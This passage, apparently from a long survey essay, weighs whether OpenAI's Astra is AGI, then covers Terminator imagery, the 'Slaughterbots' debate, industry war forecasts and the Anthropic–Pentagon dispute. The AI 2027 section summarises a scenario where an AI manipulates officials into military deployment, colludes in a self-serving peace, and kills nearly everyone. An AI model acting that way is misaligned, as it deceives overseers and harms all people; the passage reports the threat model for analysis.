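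Software that a company designs around the benchmark can score much higher. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, points out that in August Nvidia reported a score of 100 per cent for its own system on all 183 levels of the 25 published games. Anyone could study those games in advance. Astra was tested on games that ARC Prize had not published, so its scores are better evidence that it can cope with something new.

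On 96 per cent of the levels, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested. It turned what it saw into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of a game.

ARC Prize nevertheless warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while the real world is more open. According to The Next Web (2026), the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet. The foundation has always used its tests to find what machines still lack.

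### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, researchers from the field that had popularised the term AGI gave their assessment. Because no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares what was known about Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

Some of these tests are conversational, such as Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. Other tests require a body or the ability to do a job. They include Wozniak's coffee test, a test in which a robot enrols as a student, and Nilsson's employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs people are paid for. The society also included driving,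 robotics and scientific discovery.

The comparison has many gaps. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence. The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions.

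The society also insisted on distinguishing between systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery shows a lot about what OpenAI can build, but crediting Astra with it would be a mistake. People can easily make the same mistake when they speak of what "AI" can do, even though a laboratory with ten systems that each excel at one thing does not have a general one.

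### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. He objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also referred to a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The bet concerns what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The two men agreed that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks, slightly shortened, and the evidence about Astra from the time of its launch are:

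| Task | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and summarise it accurately | No direct result |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | No direct result |
| Write engaging short biographies without inventing anything | No direct result |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter; Tom's Hardware reports that it can finish the puzzle game *Portal* in a few hours |
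| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from a legal software company in OpenAI's announcement, but no test of this task |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | 74.1 per cent on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark that does not set this task |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help | No direct result |
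| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help | No direct result |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help | Helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers; a different model solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

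Marcus judged that Astra met one or two of the ten tasks, according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. That count fits the table, where the evidence is strongest for video games and mathematical proofs. Even that evidence is incomplete, since the tasks specify "almost any" game and "any" proof. For at least five of the others, nobody had checked.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, criticises the list itself, objecting that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The objection is sound, because three tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and a machine that did the other seven perfectly would still need one of those three to reach eight. It would have to match some of the most gifted people alive in at least one field, which very few people could do. The list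 works well for a bet about how far AI will get by 2027, but it sets too high a bar for AGI in the sense of a machine about as broadly intelligent as a person.

Forrester considers Astra to be AGI, but only barely. To their credit, its analysts published their criteria in August 2025, before they knew how Astra would perform. They looked for the ability to learn by itself, build tools and collaborate. They were impressed that Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of ARC games, but its learning ended with each session and they considered it a weak collaborator. However, their lowest stage of AGI requires only that a system be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most other definitions of AGI would exclude a system because it was limited in this way.

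### Astra under the four families of definition

Astra falls short of the strictest definitions based on human mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in ten abilities, including storing new long-term memories. If Forrester is right that what Astra learns disappears at the end of a session, it cannot get full marks, however good it is at mathematics. Astra meets the looser standard of Chen and colleagues, who had already accepted weaker models as generally intelligent.

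Goertzel, whose own definition belongs to this family, has been using Astra. He told Musser that he could do everything it does himself, only more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is only a mild criticism, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would easily match a typical person. But he can speak only for the tasks he has given it, and creativity is one of the abilities people ordinarily have.

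Astra has not been tested against the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter. It operates ordinary software as an office worker would, by looking at the screen and using the controls. On an offline portion of OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 per cent in about 75 minutes each. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which covers longer workflows. These scores do not suggest that it could run most offices unsupervised. They also do not settle whether it meets the Charter's definition, which requires machines to outperform humans, because a percentage of completed tasks means little without a skilled person's result on the same tasks.

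OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, is a more suitable test because it consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Yet OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* considers this the omission most worth asking about, but concedes that even an excellent score would not have settled whether Astra is AGI, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than jobs that last for months. OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese told reporters that she expected people to delegate more complex work and direct it "at a much higher level". Systems that people direct in this way would be useful, but they fall some way short of the "highly autonomous" systems described in OpenAI's Charter.

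Astra comes closest to AGI under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra now learns unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people do. It is unknown whether it would learn a trade or a new tax system as quickly.

The count of actions also excludes everything that happened before the game began. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and that it would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less. His objection is especially relevant here because Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge and practice into account. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, in its largest training run to date, and outsiders do not know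 how many game-like puzzles that training included. Astra therefore meets the standard for small games if only play is counted, but nobody can yet say whether it meets the full definition.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence has no passing score, so Astra can neither pass nor fail. Astra's results on the ARC games, which are a small sample of possible environments, suggest only that it would rank above earlier models on it.

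Before Astra appeared, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that all claims that AGI has arrived confuse success on benchmarks with intelligence. In a reply to Chen and colleagues, they wrote that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that later economic definitions weakened the term. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people at work. Their argument about benchmarks is stronger, because many benchmarks consist of tasks that a model may have practised, so a good result does not show how it would perform on other tasks. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection because its games are new, but it does not test reliability in the messy conditions of ordinary work.

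### Later models and results, to December 2026

OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, Live Science reports, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter. In the foundation's separate competition, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, using an open-source system that runs offline. Small teams can now do this well with systems they built for a contest, which is another reason to take the foundation's warning seriously.

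The new model was not an obvious step towards AGI in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, TheZvi describes it as highly intelligent but very unwise. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback TheZvi collected was negative. Nearly every employee has to understand instructions, so this weakness counts against the model under both the economic and the human-abilities definitions.

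The best systems were already far better at mathematics than an ordinary person by September, when OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That result is evidence of very high ability in one subject, but not of ability across many subjects.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown made this more limited kind of claim when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. He wrote that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", which could be true even if it is worse than an ordinary person in others.

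## Robot soldiers in film, in arms-control campaigns and in the industry's forecasts

The evidence about whether Astra is AGI came mostly from puzzles, proofs and office tasks. Outside the field, many people picture advanced AI as a soldier, often the metal skeleton with red eyes from the *Terminator* films. Campaigners, generals and AI executives have all used this picture, though they don't all mean the same kind of machine.

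### Skynet and the Terminator

*The Terminator* (1984) has two dangerous machines. Skynet is a military computer network that becomes intelligent, turns on its makers and starts a nuclear war. The Terminator is a robot in human form that Skynet sends back in time from 2029 to kill the mother of a future resistance leader.

Skynet is a general intelligence, probably a superintelligence, and it does most of its damage without a robot body because its makers have connected it to their missiles. The Terminator is an autonomous weapon. It knows its target only by name, so it finds the women called Sarah Connor in the Los Angeles telephone directory and starts killing them in order. It is far more versatile than any real weapon, since it can drive, hold a conversation and repair its own arm, but it never questions its orders. Skynet is frightening because it stops obeying people, while the Terminator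 would be just as frightening if a government had sent it.

A measure against one of these machines might not stop the other. A treaty against autonomous weapons would forbid the Terminator, but it might not cover a computer that only advises generals. A law that kept people in charge of nuclear launches would block Skynet's first move but would not restrict armed robots. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* calls for laws that keep people in charge of launches, and opens with the film's images of skulls under the tracks of robot tanks.

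The story of an inventor who loses control of a creation was already old. According to an article on the technology site Stuff, the film drew on *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and was new in combining that story with Cold War fears of nuclear war. It cost $6.4 million and earned more than twelve times as much.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, writes in his book that he is "continually struck" by these films' influence on the debate (quoted in ICDS, 2018). He has wondered what the debate would be like if nobody had made them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in an interview that robots building and launching other robots on their own were not a near-term prospect. He thinks the practical question is at what point in an attack a human makes a decision.

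### "Slaughterbots"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted to replace the Terminator with something more realistic. In November 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released "Slaughterbots", a seven-minute film, to coincide with a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its director, Stewart Sugg, writes that earlier discussions with governments had been academic and dry, and that the film was a chance to "make some noise".

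The film begins as a product launch, where an executive shows the audience a palm-sized drone that carries a camera, face-recognition software and a small explosive charge. He says $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell appears and explains that the film only combines technologies that already exist.

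The drones in the film have to fly, avoid obstacles and recognise a face, but they are not AGIs, and they obey whoever launches them. Russell is concerned that a handful of people could release ten thousand autonomous drones, whereas the same number of remotely piloted ones would need thousands of pilots. He told Breaking Defense that he was not much worried about swarms of robot tanks, because a tank costs about $9 million and there are cheaper ways to destroy a city.

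Scharre replied in December 2017 with an article that calls the film good propaganda and a bad argument for a ban. CNAS, the think tank where he worked, reprinted the opening as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He identified four assumptions behind the film: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he considered them questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful".

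Scharre accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. He thought nothing could prevent it, which is one reason he doubted that a treaty would help. But the American government was already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and he pointed out that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Larger drones in the film blow holes in walls to get past such barriers, and Scharre's answer to that was several layers of defence. He also doubted that a ban would cover such drones, because they pick out individuals so precisely.

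Russell and three colleagues answered him in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their reply at length. On mass production, they cited the Switchblade, a small armed drone that factories were already producing, and a test in which three fighter jets released 103 tiny Perdix drones that flew as a group. But the Switchblade needed a radio link to its operator and the Perdix drones were unarmed, so a government would still have had to combine the two and decide to build them in huge numbers.

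They compared the problem of defence with the Blitz. After nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties against British cities, countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, although the British had every reason to improve them. This shows that a strongly motivated government can fail for a long time. It is weaker evidence about small drones, because wire that would never stop a bomber can protect a window, although a city can't use it to protect everyone who walks to work.

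Russell and his colleagues expected the drones to become cheaper than AK-47 rifles. They estimated that the Islamic State group could have bought millions of the drones on a black market with its 2015 budget of about $2 billion. At $1,000 each, two million drones would have taken the entire budget.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Russell told Breaking Defense that people could already build a working prototype and that mass production was the remaining obstacle. He wanted a treaty with inspectors, like the one on chemical weapons, to stop companies from producing swarms openly and to detect secret factories. Scharre's point about homemade weapons doesn't weaken the case for such a treaty, because a few people in a garage can make dozens of drones but not a hundred thousand. The two sides still disagree about whether armies would mass-produce such weapons without a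 ban, and whether defences would keep up. Scharre told the same reporter that a bigger threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures. That is true, but because an attacker can choose where to strike, the defender has to pay for countermeasures everywhere.

Later events have settled little of this. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre fired a three-gram charge at a model of a head and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive, but nobody had disputed that the charge would be deadly. The institute released a sequel in 2021. It answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic by stating, in Jones (2021) in *Special Newsletter*, that such weapons had since appeared on the battlefield, but Jones doesn't name a battle. Even a confirmed case would show only that an army had used an autonomous weapon, not that terrorists could use thousands of them to carry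 out a massacre.

The film had more than two million views within weeks, by Scharre's count, and Sugg claims over 40 million across all platforms. Digital Trends reports that Amandeep Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, told the Geneva meeting that "the robots are not taking over the world". Gill was rejecting a Skynet-style machine takeover, but the film's drones take orders from people. According to Common Dreams (2017), the meeting ended with a call for further talks. It provides no evidence that the film changed any government's position, though a week is a short time for that to happen.

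### Whether science fiction changes opinion

Opponents of a ban accuse campaigners of frightening the public with the phrase "killer robots". Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the phrase or films about such robots have this effect. As they explain on the site Good Authority, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving an opinion on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards.

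Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

The experiment had about 500 people in each half, so it would usually have missed an effect smaller than roughly six percentage points. It also tested only a reminder of films that people already knew, so it can't settle Scharre's question about a world in which nobody had made them. People who distrust machines may enjoy films about evil ones, which could explain the link between heavy viewing and opposition. The reminder's extra effect on science-fiction fans is better evidence of influence because people were randomly assigned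 to receive it, but fans are a small part of the population.

An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" made no difference to support for a ban, though it seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributes most of the science-fiction language to journalists and independent bloggers, not to the campaign groups. The accusation of scaremongering therefore looks weak, at least as an explanation of public opposition.

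In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a researcher who had debated the surveys with Carpenter reports that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. A warning that the enemy is building Terminators may therefore increase support for the weapons more than the films reduce it.

### Terminators at the Pentagon

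Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collected such warnings from American officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what is in the mind of a machine that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people regarded military AI as science fiction until they had a chance to use it.

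The three men used fiction for different purposes. Selva raised a moral problem and Work described a race, while Shanahan wanted Congress to believe that the technology was no longer fiction. Work's question would be serious even if nobody ever built a humanoid robot. Scharre takes it up in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He compares war with the stock market, where trading programs react in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes, and he fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it. Fairly simple programs could start one, because the danger comes from their speed.

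Reynolds argues that talk of Terminators hides the military AI that already exists, most of which gathers data, sorts it and helps people choose targets. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images and other data, looks nothing like a Terminator, but it affects decisions about whom to kill. Reynolds also thinks the image makes better technology look like the way to safety, because no side wants to be without Terminators.

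Others blame the same films for the opposite effect. Defense News' *How the myth of 'killer robots' challenges AI integration* (2024) reports an expert's complaint that the Hollywood idea of military AI rising up makes people reluctant to adopt it. Both claims could be true of different people, but neither Reynolds nor the expert points to a programme that an official started or stopped because of a film. The quotations show that officials find the Terminator useful for explaining a problem to an audience. Showing that the films influenced decisions would require more evidence, such as minutes of a meeting in which the comparison changed someone's mind.

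The worry about speed also predates the films, since DARPA argued for automated missile defence a year before *The Terminator* came out.

### Robot forces in three forecasts

Since 2024, people who work or have worked in the AI industry have published long forecasts in which AGI or superintelligence transforms war. Three of the best known include robot or drone forces, but the robots play a smaller part than viewers of the films would expect.

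Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter on military power, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines a billion automated scientists inventing weapons day and night. He lists "roboarmies" and drone swarms among the results, but expects entirely new kinds of weapon to matter more. In his account, robots matter mainly because they could work in factories, building millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He also imagines mouse-sized drones that slip across a border and sabotage an enemy's nuclear weapons.

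Aschenbrenner also describes robot police and soldiers. A dictator could program them to be perfectly obedient, he writes, and would never again have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Gubrud warned in 1997 that automated forces would carry out orders without resistance, though he was thinking mainly of wars between states.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is closer to Skynet. It was written by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing against domestic rivals and a Chinese competitor. In the ending where nobody slows down, the American government deploys the company's AI throughout the military. According to the scenario's summary, the humans already want to deploy the AI more and more widely, and it uses the race with China as an excuse to get them to do so.

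In the scenario reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027*, America and China both build up large stocks of advanced weapons but never fight. Their AI systems negotiate a peace agreement that serves the systems' own aims. In 2030 the AI that results from this agreement kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors. Robots matter in this scenario because they can run mines and factories, so the AI can do without people. Kokotajlo expects robot factories even if things go well. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he describes a future in which most people live much as before while factories in special zones make everything they need.

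*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, predicts that hacking, not robots, will first push governments to take control of AI. He thinks this would hurt people who want to pause AI development, because they would have to explain why China's automated hackers should be allowed to get ahead.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It describes a swarm of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", each controlled locally by a powerful AI and all coordinated by a still more powerful one (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This resembles Skynet commanding an army of Terminators, except that Amodei's swarm may serve a human ruler.

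Amodei worries that such an army would need too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026) reports the example he gave in March, of one leader controlling ten million drones. By comparison, China's armed forces, the largest in the world, have about two million people. Because of this risk, Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. According to The Decoder, the four tools he fears most in autocratic hands are autonomous swarms, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI.

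### The argument from military dominance

All three forecasts include the argument that whoever first builds very capable AI will dominate everyone else militarily. Aschenbrenner develops it most fully in his chapter and concludes that the United States must stay well ahead of China. The argument depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

The industry's forecast begins with the claim that AI will speed up research so much that decades of progress in weapons take a few years. *The AI guys meet national security* dismisses this as the old idea of a technological singularity, which it says will probably never happen. *AI 2027* accepts the claim and builds its plot on it. AI's success in mathematics since then makes rapid progress more plausible in subjects where a computer can check the answer. But a new missile or submarine detector has to work in the air or the sea, and somebody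 has to build and test it. Aschenbrenner concedes that such obstacles could slow progress, but replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require anything godlike.

He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead wins wars. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Gubrud drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same war, because Iraq had been isolated and an equal rival would not be. The coalition also only had to drive an army out of Kuwait. In Afghanistan, the United States had at least as large a technological lead and still failed to keep its chosen government in power. A believer in robot armies could answer that obedient machines would make occupation much easier, because they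 don't get tired and voters wouldn't demand their return.

Ferguson (2025) makes a broader historical objection in *Ghost in the Machine*. When two sides with similar technology are fighting for survival, each escalates in response to the other, and in the end only large numbers of people can decide the war. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to let countries fight wars with few people. Aschenbrenner's case assumes that one side is far ahead, so the objection doesn't refute it, but it does describe what would happen if the lead were smaller than he expects.

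A country also has to turn its lead in software into a lead in weapons. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that in the Industrial Revolution nations rose and fell according to how rapidly they industrialised. If AI is similar, the country that puts it to use fastest may overtake the one that invents it. Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve this problem by building more factories, with economic growth in the tens of per cent a year. If the leader's economy grows by 30 per cent a year and its rival's by 3 per cent, the leader's economy grows about tenfold relative to its rival's in ten years (1.3¹⁰ / 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 10). After two years the relative gain is only about 59 per cent, which is large but far smaller than the gap between the coalition and Iraq. Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of months could be enough. An advantage that early would have to come from hacking, biological weapons or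 small swarms that threaten an enemy's leaders, because the robot factories would have barely started production.

The hardest premise to defend is that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors to meet each missile that gets through. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The other 1 per cent is three missiles, which could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads. A government would have to trust an untested defence to work almost perfectly the first time. Its rival, about to lose its deterrent, would have a reason to attack first, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous".

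Aschenbrenner's case for a race also requires China to be a serious competitor. He argued in a 2024 essay that China could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the best algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later compared the essay's forecasts with events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had predicted a response suited to a security threat, but the actual response included looser export controls and commercial deals.

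Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. In the 1980s America and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained anything by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country with a secret programme could come to dominate the world. This argument holds only if such a short lead really is decisive. Cheating might also be difficult to hide, since he expects the largest computing clusters to need 100 gigawatts of electricity, and inspectors could hardly miss the power stations. However, a country that had stolen a finished system might need much less electricity.

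Finally, the country that builds the AI has to be able to control it. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a lead of about two years, part of which America could spend on making its systems safe. *AI 2027* accepts that superintelligence brings enormous power, but in its worst ending the race leads people to hand the military to a machine they don't control, so no country wins. Every month of delay helps the rival if control is easy, but a government that wins the race in a hurry may lose everything if control is hard.

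Amodei shares the fear of China and argues that his company should help to defend democracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls this reasoning strange, because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Repression inside China does not by itself show that America needs new weapons. But Amodei also fears a worldwide dictatorship, which would threaten Americans too. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as beyond human control, even though leaders like him choose to take part in it. He could reply that the race would go on without Anthropic, though every competitor could make the same excuse.

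### How investors and weapons companies use the picture

Some of the people who make this argument stand to gain from it. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised his prediction that superintelligence would become America's most important defence project and noted that he was an AI investor. He later founded a fund, also called Situational Awareness, which manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Critics of Amodei point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. These interests are a reason to check the argument's premises carefully, but they don't show which premises are false.

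The argument also appears in military writing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and calls for the military profession to advise policymakers on how to do so.

Skynet is a poor image for selling weapons, since no army wants to buy a machine that might rebel. Weber (2023) argues in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* that the military and the arms industry present autonomous weapons as precise and clean, and play down what they could do. This sales image includes the Terminator's speed and obedience but omits the rebellion and most of the deaths.

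Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, observe that people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a drone to a computer virus, and fill the gaps in the definition with their own imagination. They regard fully autonomous weapons beyond all human control as largely a conceptual possibility. They also describe how fiction can influence policy directly, since some armed forces deliberately use invented stories about future wars to inform their planning, a method called "red teaming". Even in these cases, it is hard to say which decisions would have been different without the stories.

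*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, connects such stories to money, arguing that innovations in military AI look inevitable but often depend on hype and "venture-capital storylines". In one essay, Marijn Hoijtink examines the popular description of Ukraine as a laboratory for new weapons. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said he wants the country to be the world's research laboratory for technology. White Stork, the company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has tested AI-guided drone prototypes at the front.

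Hoijtink thinks the idea of war as an experiment protects these projects from criticism, because their supporters can count every failure as a lesson for the next attempt. The Pentagon and NATO have also set up offices and funds to bring start-ups into defence, and talk of experiments and races accompanied these decisions. But Ukraine was fighting off a larger invader and urgently needed cheap drones, regardless of what the industry in California was saying. To separate the influence of this talk from that of military need, one would need to find projects that armies funded because of the talk despite poor results in the field.

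Research grants offer more direct evidence of influence, because applicants have to propose work that fits what the funder asks for. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon funding calls between 2007 and 2023, and read selected programmes closely. Even calls for basic research, which is supposedly done without a particular use in mind, steered applicants towards military goals. One fellowship offered money for "blue sky" research but required a connection to long-term national security, and suggested work on linking soldiers' brains to future AI agents. In its calls, the Pentagon also tended to praise the progress so far and then name one remaining problem, which justified another round of funding.

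Widder and colleagues studied what the Pentagon hoped to fund, not the contracts it signed. Their study is still relevant to universities. Carnegie Mellon, for example, gets 42 per cent of its research money from the Department of Defense. In the funding calls the study quotes, the Pentagon asks for better target recognition, battlefield sensors and drone swarms that monitor people's movements. None of this requires a humanoid robot or a machine that turns on its makers, and much of it resembles the unglamorous software that Reynolds says the Terminator obscures.

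## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

In early 2026 the American government fell out with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, over two limits in the company's terms of use, one of which ruled out fully autonomous weapons. The military was by then using Claude in a war with Iran to analyse intelligence and plan operations, not to control robots.

### The contract and its two exclusions

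American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It wanted AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for a range of military work. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, describes the military's relationship with all four companies as intimate.

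Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. These terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon did not at first regard the limits as a danger, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in place, after 18 months of vetting.

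### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent three months exchanging draft wording.

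Two events in January made agreement harder. One was a memorandum issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system does not do quite what people want.

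The other event was the American raid on Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards, Anthropic asked Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Michael heard it as a threat. He wondered what would happen to American troops if a safeguard or a refusal disabled the software during the next fight. Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work, so the Pentagon had no replacement ready. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how it had used Claude.

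Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. Anthropic had until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published two days after the meeting. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential.

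### The reasons on each side

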